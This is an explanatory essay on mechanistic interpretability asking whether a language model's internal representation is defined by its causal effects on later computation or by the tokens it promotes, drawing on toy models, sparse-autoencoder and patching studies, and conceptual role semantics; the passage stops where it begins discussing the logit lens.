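# Causal role or label: what makes an internal representation the concept it is

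## What a concept, its causal role and its label are inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks carry out their computations, based on their internal numbers as well as their inputs and outputs. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often find a recurring internal pattern and identify it as the model's representation of Paris, or of deception. Two kinds of fact can support such a claim. One is the pattern's causal role, which is its effect on the model's later computation across contexts. The other is its label, which is the word or category it makes the model more likely to produce.

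Two representations can share a label but have different causal roles. Suppose a model is partway through a sentence about France, and two patterns inside it, u and v, are both labeled "Paris". Each raises the score of "Paris" as the next word by the same amount. Later stages of the model do nothing further with u, but they respond to v by also raising the score of "French". Whether the model has one concept of Paris represented twice or two concepts with the same name depends on how concepts are individuated, that is, on what makes two representations the same concept. On this question, u and v are one concept if the label is what matters and two if the causal role is.

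### Streams, directions and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what models are ready to put into words, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer does this to the stream h:

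new h = old h + (what attention adds) + (what the MLP adds)

Attention mostly moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at a position. At the first layer, the stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding multiplies the stream to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

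Because each layer adds to the residual stream, what it writes can affect the output in two ways. The unembedding can read it directly, or later layers can read it and write something else in response. Much of the difficulty with labels and causal roles comes from the effects through later layers.

A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream's space, and the stream's value at a given position may have a large component along it or none. Researchers tend to prefer directions to single neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The idea that concepts lie along directions is a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to it and treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

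To find directions without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first model's activations, the values its internal vectors take as it processes text. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer vector a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec a + b_dec. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x closely while using few nonzero entries in a. Each entry of a is the activation strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE may copy activations accurately and still miss how the model computes with them.

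In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation and measures the effect. Steering adds a vector, such as a multiple of a feature's direction, ablation removes one, and patching swaps in an activation from another run of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the RAVEL benchmark for its tests, which illustrates patching well. The experimenter takes a representation from a prompt about Tokyo and puts it into a prompt that asks which country Paris is in. The test is whether the model now answers "Japan" while its answers about the language and continent of Paris stay the same.

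### What makes it so, and how one finds out

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. In their example, the word "bank" is ambiguous, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same wherever it appears. The definition does not include a standard for when two occurrences count as the same unit, and the dispute between u and v is about that standard.

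Philosophers have long worked on a version of this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it as the search for a theory of content, an account of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. How to choose good probes and interventions is a separate question of method. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "psychosemantics" for theories of what gives internal states their content. According to that paper, someone who had a complete theory of this kind, and who also knew an AI system's full algorithmic state and the relevant facts about its environment, should be able to work out what the system believes and wants.

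The two questions are easy to confuse because both theories can draw on the same kinds of evidence. Someone who thinks the label makes the concept may still run interventions, amplifying a feature to see which tokens become more likely. Someone who thinks the causal role makes the concept may start by reading off the tokens a feature promotes, as a quick guess at its role. So the choice to intervene on a feature or read out its tokens doesn't show which theory is right, or commit a researcher to either one.

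A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a text concerns Paris, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests need not be its only representation of refusal. Similarly, u and v in the opening case could plausibly represent the same concept, even though they are different directions.

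### Other things that go by "role" and "label"

Papers on language models use the word "role" for several things unrelated to effects on later computation. One is grammatical use, the job a word does in its sentence or program. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, reads the neurons of a code model at the token "for" when it opens a loop in Python. He then subtracts the average reading for the same token elsewhere, such as in a comment or a list comprehension, so that what remains reflects the use and not the token. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) applies the word to variables, such as a "stepper" that counts through a loop or a "walker" that moves along a data structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a role can be a position, such as the third token inside the definition of a certain function. Linguists use "semantic roles" to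 mean roles within a sentence, such as who acts and who is acted on. In "the dog bit the postman", the dog is the agent and the postman is the patient.

All of these are facts about the text. A neuron might respond to every "for" that opens a loop, and to nothing else, without any later layer using its output. It would then carry information about grammatical use but have no causal role.

"Causal role" can mean only a feature's effects on later computation, or it can also include what causes the feature to activate. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use the wider sense in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, where it covers both how inputs activate a feature and how the feature changes outputs. Functional role semantics, the philosophical tradition behind the criteria for representation that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large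 Language Models* (2025) reports, also counts both what brings a state about and what the state leads to. Only the narrower sense, which is limited to later effects, contrasts clearly with a label.

Labels vary too. The simplest is a single token that a direction promotes. More often, a direction promotes a list of tokens, such as "hair", "Hair" and "hairs", and the label is a promoted category that summarises the list. In one method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, another language model writes this summary from the fifty tokens that the feature promotes most and the fifty it suppresses most, so the category depends partly on the model that writes it.

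An input description is a human-readable account of the texts that activate a feature. People often treat it as the feature's label, but it can be badly wrong as one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition (its input description) and promotes the idea of war (its promoted category). Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

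The same study measured how much this matters, using features and neurons from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. A judge model received a description of a feature and three sets of generated text, and had to pick the set produced by amplifying that feature. The other two sets came from amplifying other features chosen at random. Descriptions based on activating inputs generally did worse on this test than descriptions based on promoted tokens, but generally did better at predicting which new sentences would activate the feature. The gaps ran as high as 15 to 30 per cent. *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary of features for several models, reports that features that detect month names or citation years never steered a model successfully, at any strength.

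### A model with four coordinates

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the difference between label and causal role exact. Its residual stream has four coordinates, x1 to x4. The unembedding reads two of them: the logit of "Paris" is the final value of x1, and the logit of "French" is the final value of x3. Between the point of intervention and the unembedding stands a single layer, which adds x2 to x3 and adds x4 to x1. In terms of the stream before that layer,

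logit(Paris) = x1 + x4

logit(French) = x3 + x2

The direct effect of a direction is the change it makes to the logits through the unembedding alone. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes through later layers. We can add each of the following directions to the residual stream.

| Direction | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0, 0, 0) | Paris +1 | Paris +1 |
| v = (1, 1, 0, 0) | Paris +1 | Paris +1, French +1 |
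| q = (0, 0, 0, 1) | none | Paris +1 |
| u − q = (1, 0, 0, −1) | Paris +1 | none |

The directions u and v are the pair from the opening. Applying the unembedding directly to each gives the same result, because v's second coordinate has no effect on it. The layer then copies that coordinate into x3, which raises the score for "French".

By contrast, adding q changes the logits exactly as adding u does, but q shows nothing when read through the unembedding, so someone might discard it as meaningless. The vectors u and q are also perpendicular, while u and v are 45 degrees apart, so geometric closeness is a misleading guide to total effect here. The last row follows because u and q have the same total effect, so their difference has none, even though it looks just like "Paris" through the unembedding.

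The directions u and q have the same causal role as far as the logits are concerned. But q leaves a 1 in x4 after the layer has acted, and u does not. Nothing in this model reads x4 again, but if an added layer did, the causal roles of u and q could differ. So anyone who claims that two representations share a causal role has to specify how much of the later computation the claim covers.

The layer in this model is also simpler than a real one, because it does the same thing on every prompt. Suppose it added x4 to x1 only on prompts whose answer is a place. Then u and q would have equal total effects on those prompts and unequal effects on all others, and an experimenter who tried a single prompt about capitals would conclude that they matched. This is why the definition of causal role includes the words "across contexts".

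The label is also ambiguous, because q has no label if we go by its direct effect but has the label "Paris" if we go by its total effect. Researchers use both readings. The logit lens, an old and simple tool, applies the unembedding to a vector from an intermediate layer, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this captures only the direct effect. Other methods also include effects that pass through later layers. One of these is the J-lens, which finds the direction at a given layer that, on average, most raises the model's tendency to output a given token now or later.

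We can inspect every number in the four-coordinate model, but we can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether u and v are one concept. We can only identify which facts each answer would depend on.

### The same gap in real models

Direct and total effects differ widely in practice. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured both for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the direct effect by passing a layer's output through the unembedding, and the total effect by replacing that output with one from a different prompt and letting the rest of the model run.

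In most layers, the total effect of replacing the layer's output differed from its direct effect, and for most prompts it was smaller, even though the replacement can also disrupt everything downstream. The total effect was smaller because later layers compensated for the loss. When one attention layer was ablated, another often replaced part of its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored roughly 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablations of early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct ones. These figures concern whole layers, and a single direction might behave differently, but they make it unsafe to assume that we can tell what a representation does from the unembedding.

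*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studies SAE features in two Gemma 2 models and includes a single-feature case close to the toy model. One feature from layer 8 activates on the word "primary", and its direction, read through the unembedding, gives "primary" in various spellings. Steering strongly with this feature made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 reads as "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Both features have a clear label by direct effect, but only the second makes the model write the word it is labelled with.

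The "school" text comes from steering so strong that the output collapsed into repetition, so it is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths. At a medium setting the model wrote about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect, though it looks like a step in the same direction. The wider pattern does not depend on this one feature. Across 100 random features per layer, those in the first half of the model tended to match the tokens that activated them but barely promote those tokens, while the reverse was true in the last third.

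### Two ways to match

If labels and causal roles can diverge, a matching experiment can measure how often they do. It pairs representations by one standard and measures how far they agree by another, either within one model or across several. Pairing representations across models always requires some standard, because nothing in the residual stream singles out particular axes and there is no reason to expect the coordinates of two separately trained models to line up.

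The first kind of test holds the label fixed and compares causal roles. An experimenter collects directions that all promote "Paris", intervenes on each, and checks whether the rest of the model responds the same way. In the toy model, the experimenter would find u and v. *SharedSAE* reports an experiment of this kind. Of 90 shared features, 88 had the same concept in all four models. The researchers then steered each model with its own version of a feature and compared the thirty tokens that rose most. A similar test holds a word fixed and varies its grammatical use, as Wilam's does with "for", but it bears on causal role only if it measures effects as well as activations.

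The second kind of experiment fixes the role and compares labels. The experimenter looks for representations that change later computation in the same way over many prompts, then checks what each one promotes. This would find u and q. Unlike the first kind, however, the definitions can guarantee the result. If "same role" means the same total effect on the logits, and the label is the token that the total effect raises most, the labels must agree. To learn anything, the experimenter has to take the label from a different source, such as the direct effect, or measure the role by something other than the output scores, such as the representation's effect on the layers in between.

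## The view that a concept is what it does to later computation

If concepts are distinguished by their causal roles, u and v are two concepts, because only v also raises the score of "French". Philosophers developed this idea before language models existed, calling it functional role semantics or conceptual role semantics. In this family of theories, a thought or symbol gets its content from how a thinker uses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* contrasts that use with what the thought or symbol is made of and with whatever merely accompanies it.

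### Content as use in thought

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, holds that a concept's content is determined by its functional role, which includes what it does in perception, in inference and in the reasoning that leads to action. His clearest examples are logical concepts. Suppose a thinker has a symbol C that joins any two thoughts P and Q into a third, C(P, Q). C expresses "and" if the thinker takes C(P, Q) to follow obviously from P and Q together, and takes both P and Q to follow obviously from C(P, Q). The symbol's shape is irrelevant, and there is no object called "and" for it to resemble. Other concepts depend more on perception, but even a colour concept has inferential connections. For example, greenness is a sign that some fruits are unripe, and an object that is red at a certain place and time is not also green there.

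Harman also separates the use of symbols in calculation from their use in communication, and he takes calculation to be the basic use. Someone adding up a column of figures is not normally communicating with anyone, and reports the total only afterwards. Harman was not writing about language models, but his distinction gives a good reason to prefer causal role to label when describing their representations. A label describes what a representation would lead the model to produce, but much of the computation in the middle layers may be intermediate work that never appears in the text.

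Only some of a symbol's effects belong to its content. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines conceptual role as "total causal role, abstractly described", and illustrates the abstraction with herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, and perhaps they occasionally amuse penguins, but a description of their culinary role would leave out the effect on penguins. Conceptual role similarly includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference and decision.

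Block's other analogy is a computer that accepts and displays decimal numbers but does its arithmetic in binary. When a user types 3 + 4, the machine turns this into 11 + 100, computes 111 and displays 7. If we set aside the two translation steps, the decimal "3" and the binary "11" have the same computational role, though they look different. One of the view's main attractions for interpretability is that it allows representations that look different to be the same concept, since the same content might lie along different directions in different layers or models.

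The theory also explains how people learn terms that they cannot define one at a time. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the example of "force", "mass" and "momentum". Students of Newtonian mechanics learn to use these words together in solving problems, because the words have no definitions in independent terms.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed an exact standard of sameness in 1977, which Block reports. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

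P(A | S) = P(B | S) for every other sentence S,

where P is the thinker's degree of belief. In other words, no piece of evidence would ever move the thinker's confidence in one without moving it equally in the other. Block objects that these roles are not quite causal, and he doubts that degrees of belief can capture how people come up with new hypotheses. The demand is also enormous. By Harman's count, thirty evidence propositions already require a billion conditional probabilities.

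### Criteria for representation in a language model

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) applies this tradition to language models. It gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent z, where z can be an object, a property or nearly anything else. R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the surrounding conditions.

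The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures it as mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is the average surprise at finding out the value of R, and H(R | z) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. Any value above zero will do, and since almost everything correlates with almost everything else, almost everything passes. A successful probe establishes this condition and none of the others.

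Yetman uses a map of Toronto to illustrate what the other conditions add. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver's route depends on the information about streets but not on the information about ink, so the map represents only the streets. If its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk, it would not meet the conditions for representing the streets either.

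*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* attributes a stronger requirement to both Yetman and Williams (2026): a feature represents X only if it plays a causal role in the model's robust X-related behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains successful performance. In the original text, Yetman deliberately does not require success. A driver who always misaligns the map's compass rose will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map. The same representation can support robust success or robust failure, depending on the procedure that uses it.

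The same paper applies the causal condition to a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on descriptions of it in many languages. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can change the output, but as with the "primary" feature, steering this strong is poor evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

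These four conditions concern whether a state represents anything at all, and none of them settles when two states represent the same thing. Yetman also stays neutral on whether a model's representations are concepts. A supporter of the role view has to add that two states are the same concept because they have the same effects on later computation, and needs a way to test whether they do.

### Swapping one state for another

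Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) supply the tools for such a test in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask what it takes for a brain or a neural network to implement an algorithm, and answer that the algorithm must be a causal abstraction of the system, meaning a simpler causal model that responds to interventions as the system does once we translate between the two.

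A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and holding it at some value. Patching, also called an interchange intervention, holds the variable at the value it would have if the model were given a different input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small circuit. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise. Here is a simplified version of the network they pair with it:

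h1 = max(0, A1 − A2), h2 = max(0, A2 − A1)

h3 = max(0, A3 − A4), h4 = max(0, A4 − A3)

y = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)|

We translate y = 0 as C = 1, and any larger y as C = 0. We hypothesize that h1 and h2 jointly correspond to B1, with equal values meaning 1 and unequal values meaning 0, though no single unit in the network corresponds to it.

To test it, start with the base input (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so all four hidden values are 0, y is 0, and C is 1. Next, run the network on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), and record h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Then go back to the base input, insert the recorded values, and let the rest of the network run. Now y is 1, which translates as C = 0. The corresponding swap in the circuit takes B1 = 0 from the source run and puts it into the base run, where B2 is 1, and again C is 0. The network and the circuit agree on this swap. For the circuit to be an abstraction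 of the network, they must agree on all such swaps, at either pair or at both. Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the circuit, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates interventions and τ translates results. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the circuit.

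There are only three possible patterns for the first pair of hidden units, so we can list what each does to the output C.

| Values inserted at (h1, h2) | C when A3 = A4 | C when A3 ≠ A4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and they carry different information, since one occurs when A1 is larger and the other when A2 is larger. Yet swapping one for the other never changes y, because the rest of the network uses only the sum of the two values. This suggests a criterion for the role view, that two states are the same concept if swapping them leaves later computation unchanged across contexts. On this criterion, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are one concept, roughly "the first two inputs differ". A probe could still tell them apart, but the network does not use the difference. This criterion resembles Field's, but it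 uses contexts instead of sentences of evidence and swaps instead of conditional probabilities.

As with u and q, a narrow set of contexts could mislead us. If C were 1 only when B1 and B2 were both 1, all three patterns would seem to be the same concept on any input with A3 ≠ A4. In real models, claims about a representation's role sometimes hold on one set of prompts but not on another.

### Tracing number through a small model

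Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use swaps of this kind to study how Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model continues "The men in the park" with "are" and not "is". Their account of what features mean is openly behaviourist. The prompt is the stimulus, the tokens the model produces are the response, and the features in between get their meaning from the causal chains they belong to.

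The researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention and MLP layers and wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They measured the response by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms in 367 verb pairs, as in ln(P("is") / P("are")), and gave less weight to verbs the model was unlikely to produce in that context.

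One of the features they traced comes from the first MLP and marks plural nouns. It sits on the subject, "dogs", while the model chooses the verb several tokens later, so attention has to carry the information across. At the last token, a feature from the final attention layer promotes plural verbs. To see whether the early feature drives the late one, Solinsky and Pakhomov took the plural sentence, set the early feature to its value in the singular sentence, and measured how far the late feature moved:

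strength = (value after the swap − plural value) / (singular value − plural value)

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect on the late feature, and 1 means the feature took on its full singular value. The average strength was 0.75. A single attention head accounted for more than half of the effect.

The opposite swap, which gives the singular sentence the plural value, worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov think this suggests that the model treats the singular as the default and mainly marks the plural. In all their sets of sentences, the most important mechanism was plural nouns suppressing a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs. They also found mostly plural features in the embeddings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though Llama's dominant feature was better at making verbs plural than its removal was at making them singular.

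The study shows why it is useful to follow a feature's effects through the model. One plural feature in Pythia's embedding layer responds mainly to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and another mainly to people, such as "farmers" and "women". We could not learn from lists of these nouns that both features push a later verb towards the plural. But this shared effect does not establish that the two features are one concept. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured effects on the number of the verb, and sentences about farmers presumably use different verbs from sentences about lamps. The features could share a role in agreement and have different roles in the rest of the computation.

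### Does any difference make a new concept?

Block says the crucial question for his theory is when two conceptual roles are identical. Suppose one person would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another would not. If every inference counts, they have different concepts of a tiger. Some philosophers accept this kind of view, known as holism. Rapaport, for example, holds in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of the theory, argue that holism rules out a workable psychology, because a generalisation about how people think about tigers requires more than one person to have the concept.

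The same objection applies more strongly to the swapping criterion, because logits can differ in the tenth decimal place. Two models trained from different random starting points would almost never respond to a swap in exactly the same way, and neither would one model before and after another training step. Taken literally, the criterion implies that no two models share a concept and that hardly any concept survives training.

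One reply is to count only some effects as part of the concept. Block's 1997 survey lists several candidates, including the inferences that hold by virtue of meaning alone, those that Christopher Peacocke calls primitively compelling, and, following Paul Horwich, the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Each choice has difficulties. Block points out that if we keep only what seems true of cats by definition, and drop facts such as that they can probably purr, "cat" gets the same meaning as "dog". *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) argues that Peacocke's account is circular and relies on a dubious distinction between transitions that constitute a concept and those that depend on factual beliefs. That distinction is hard to draw in a language model. A direction for Paris may raise the scores of "France", "Seine" and "Olympics", and the weights that produce these effects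 are not sorted into definitions and facts.

I think causal abstraction offers the role theorist a better reply, because it gives a reason to ignore particular differences. In the worked case, every y above zero translates as C = 0, so two networks could produce different values of y and still implement the same circuit. Their states could then have the same role at the level of the circuit. For this reply to work, someone has to propose an algorithm that both networks implement.

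### Which effects count

We can map more than one algorithm onto the same system. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes B1 as before but computes its final answer, D, in one step from all four inputs, without computing B2. We can still define B2 for this circuit, as 1 when B1 and D are equal and 0 otherwise, and the circuit described this way is identical to the original. Holding the new B2 at 1 means forcing D to equal B1. If we allow interventions like that, we will find a state for "the last two inputs match" in a system with no separate part that computes it. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for mapping algorithms onto systems may allow too many claims about representation.

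Ordinary experiments have a similar problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia's fifth layer that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it on the last token of prompts like "The dogs that the cat sees". Judging by its effects, the feature seemed to be part of the mechanism that makes the next verb agree with "dogs". But when they did not intervene, it followed the number of the nearer noun, "cat". They concluded that the model does not use the feature for agreement with the distant subject in such sentences.

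Other results from the same study show that conclusions about a feature's causal role depend on the intervention. A search that saves compute by using gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change, found only one of three plural-noun features on one set of sentences, although all three had strong effects there when the researchers changed them by a realistic amount. In another test, the researchers removed SAE features one at a time from an important attention head's query vector, which helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. About 11 per cent of these removals cut the connection between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half, but so did nearly 12 per cent of removals of random vectors.

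A role theorist can answer that a state's effects count only at the values and in the places where the model itself produces that state. Interchange interventions partly meet this condition because their values come from real inputs, unlike a feature held at ten times its maximum. Solinsky and Pakhomov add the requirement that a feature that supposedly makes verbs plural should, in normal operation, take one range of values where a plural verb is appropriate and a separate range where it is not. This seems a sensible repair, but it makes the view less purely about later computation because it also considers what activates the feature. Harman and Block would not object, because their notion of functional role always included causes as well as effects.

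### How a representation could be wrong

If everything a state does helps to fix its content, it is unclear how the state could ever misrepresent. People sometimes apply the word "dog" to coyotes. If that use is part of the word's conceptual role, the theory must explain why it is a mistake about dogs rather than a correct use of a word for dogs and some coyotes. Block's 1997 survey describes a version of this problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke. One person says "57 + 65 = 5" by mistake. Another gives the same answer correctly, because by "+" they mean a function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers except this one.

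Some defenders of the theory appeal to what people would do on reflection, since someone who means addition would be disposed to correct a wrong answer. Critics reply that two people could share all these dispositions and still mean different functions. Other defenders look for an idealised role that leaves out mistakes, much as the law of free fall leaves out friction. They then need a principled way to tell which of a person's responses are mistakes and which are part of the role.

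How pressing the problem is depends on what the theory has to explain. Jacqueline Harding's earlier criteria, which Yetman discusses, require that a model's activations be able, in principle, to misrepresent a property. Yetman drops this requirement. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still serves a driver who stays on the highways, so inaccuracy alone does not explain failure. This is a good argument against using error as a test for whether something is a representation, but it doesn't explain what makes the rest of the map inaccurate.

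A feature in Pythia shows how a representation's causes and effects can support different accounts of what it represents. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, to agree with "minister". Pythia has particular trouble with sentences of this form, and Solinsky and Pakhomov trace much of the trouble to a feature that promotes plural verbs. The plural subject, "lawyers", activates the feature, and the model copies it onto the tokens of the clause that follows. Removing it from the last token increased the preference for a singular verb. The feature may correctly represent that the main subject is plural, in which case later layers misuse it, or it may falsely represent that the next verb is plural. What activates the feature supports the first reading, while its effects support the second. An exact account of those effects would not decide between the readings,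 which is why some theories add a further ingredient, such as the function that training gave the state.

### From the same role to similar roles

Block guessed in 1986 that a science of meaning would replace the choice between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. He compares this to how decision theory replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. For a language model, we could swap two internal states in many contexts and average how much later computation changes, instead of requiring no change for the states to count as the same concept.

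This makes holism much less of a problem. Two models can have similar concepts of Paris even if only one associates the city with the Olympics, and a concept can change gradually during training. It also fits what researchers already do. In their diagrams, Solinsky and Pakhomov put features in one box if they came from the same layer component and token and shared more than 60 per cent of their incoming and outgoing connections. They suspect that the SAE split a single feature into two plural-noun features, because the two differed so little in their effects on later features. If two features had to have exactly the same role to be the same concept, even that small difference would make these separate concepts.

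But we cannot count concepts by similarity. Suppose two states count as the same concept when they lead to the same output in at least nine contexts out of ten. States a and b might agree in nine, and b and c in nine, while a and c agree in only eight. Then a is the same concept as b, and b the same as c, but a is not the same as c, which is impossible because sameness is transitive. A supporter of the gradient can therefore ask how close u and v are, but not whether they are one concept or two.

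The answer depends on which effects we count, the difficulty raised earlier, and on how heavily we weight them. In the four-coordinate model, the total effects of u and v on the logits of "Paris" and "French" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, where 1 means they point the same way. If we look only at "Paris", the two match. If we give "French" double weight, the similarity falls to about 0.45.

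To compare two models, we also have to say which effect in one corresponds to which effect in the other. If the models use the same vocabulary, we can compare their output scores, since raising the score for "French" is the same kind of effect in both. A role theorist who does this is describing roles by the words that states promote, while denying that those words are what make a state the concept it is.

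## The view that a concept is the word or category it promotes

On the label view, words define concepts as well as providing a common measure for comparing models. Two representations are the same concept if they promote the same word or category of words. The extra effect of v on "French" is then a further fact about how the model uses its one concept of Paris.

### What speaks for labels

The main attraction of this view is that anyone with a model's weights can compute which tokens a direction promotes, and two people using the same method will get the same list. A label is also easy to test, since strengthening the direction should make the word more likely. Describing a causal role, by contrast, requires choosing which contexts to examine, which effects to count and how much weight to give each one.

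Labels also give different models a common vocabulary. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters share one list of about 32,000 tokens, although their residual streams have different sizes and unrelated axes. A researcher can look for "Paris" in each without first working out which directions correspond.

The view also avoids two problems with the causal-role view. Having the same top token is transitive, so we can count concepts instead of only measuring how similar they are. The view avoids holism because a model can stop associating tigers with danger and still have a direction that promotes "tiger". Both advantages require the label to be a single token. If the label is a ranked list, two lists can partly overlap, and we again have to decide how much overlap makes two concepts the same.

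Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that a language model can act only by producing tokens. A format already aligned with the vocabulary would therefore be convenient for later layers to use, which may be a deeper reason to expect words to matter inside the model. The argument is speculative and depends on the kind of output. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart to this format.

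### Who holds it, and who only uses it

*Vocabulary-Defined Semantics* (2024) comes closest to an explicit theory of this view. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector, called a semantic basis. The basis for "Paris" is the vector that, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix W, comes closest to the ideal output, a score of 1 for "Paris" and 0 for every other token. The paper computes it as s = eW⁺, where e is the ideal output and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The meaning of any other vector depends on its cosine similarity to these bases, and grouping vectors by their nearest basis divides the space into regions, one per token.

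In the four-coordinate model, the basis for "Paris" is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the direction u. The direction v has a similarity of 0.71 to this basis and 0 to the basis for "French", so it falls in the same region as u. The direction q has a similarity of 0 to both bases, so it belongs to neither region, even though adding it raises the score of "Paris".

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) calls this "a semantic theory for language models" and treats each token as the symbol of one typical meaning. Other papers use the same vectors as common reference points between models. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) uses them to transfer knowledge between models of different sizes, and *SeMe* (2025) uses them to merge models. Such methods need the bases to align well enough for the task, so they could succeed even if tokens were poor guides to what concepts are.

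A more careful version defines a concept by a contrast between words. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park and colleagues define a two-valued concept, such as English versus French, by pairs of outputs that differ only in that respect. The concept has a direction in the unembedding if the difference between the two tokens' vectors points the same way for every pair. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives examples such as "good" minus "bueno" and "bad" minus "malo", whose average is a direction for English as opposed to Spanish. This definition suits categories better than one based on single tokens, but it still requires the concept to have two values and single-token examples of each.

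In addition to a label, Park and colleagues require that adding the matching direction to the model's activations change the concept in the output without changing other concepts that can vary independently of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits them with showing that definitions by word pairs, by probes and by steering can be unified by a suitable choice of inner product, which determines how angles between vectors are measured. The survey also finds that much of the literature justifies its tools by assuming that concepts are directions, without testing the assumption.

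Most researchers who label representations with words make no claim about whether the word is what makes a representation the concept it is. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes directions by the tokens they make a model more likely to say. This doesn't imply that two directions with the same tokens would be the same concept. Neel Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, thinks it highly unlikely that concepts and tokens match one to one. He notes that many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that reaches twenty-two partway through a sum probably has a direction for twenty-two.

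### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The usual way to read a label off an activation goes back to 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. It treats an activation h from a middle layer as though it were the final one:

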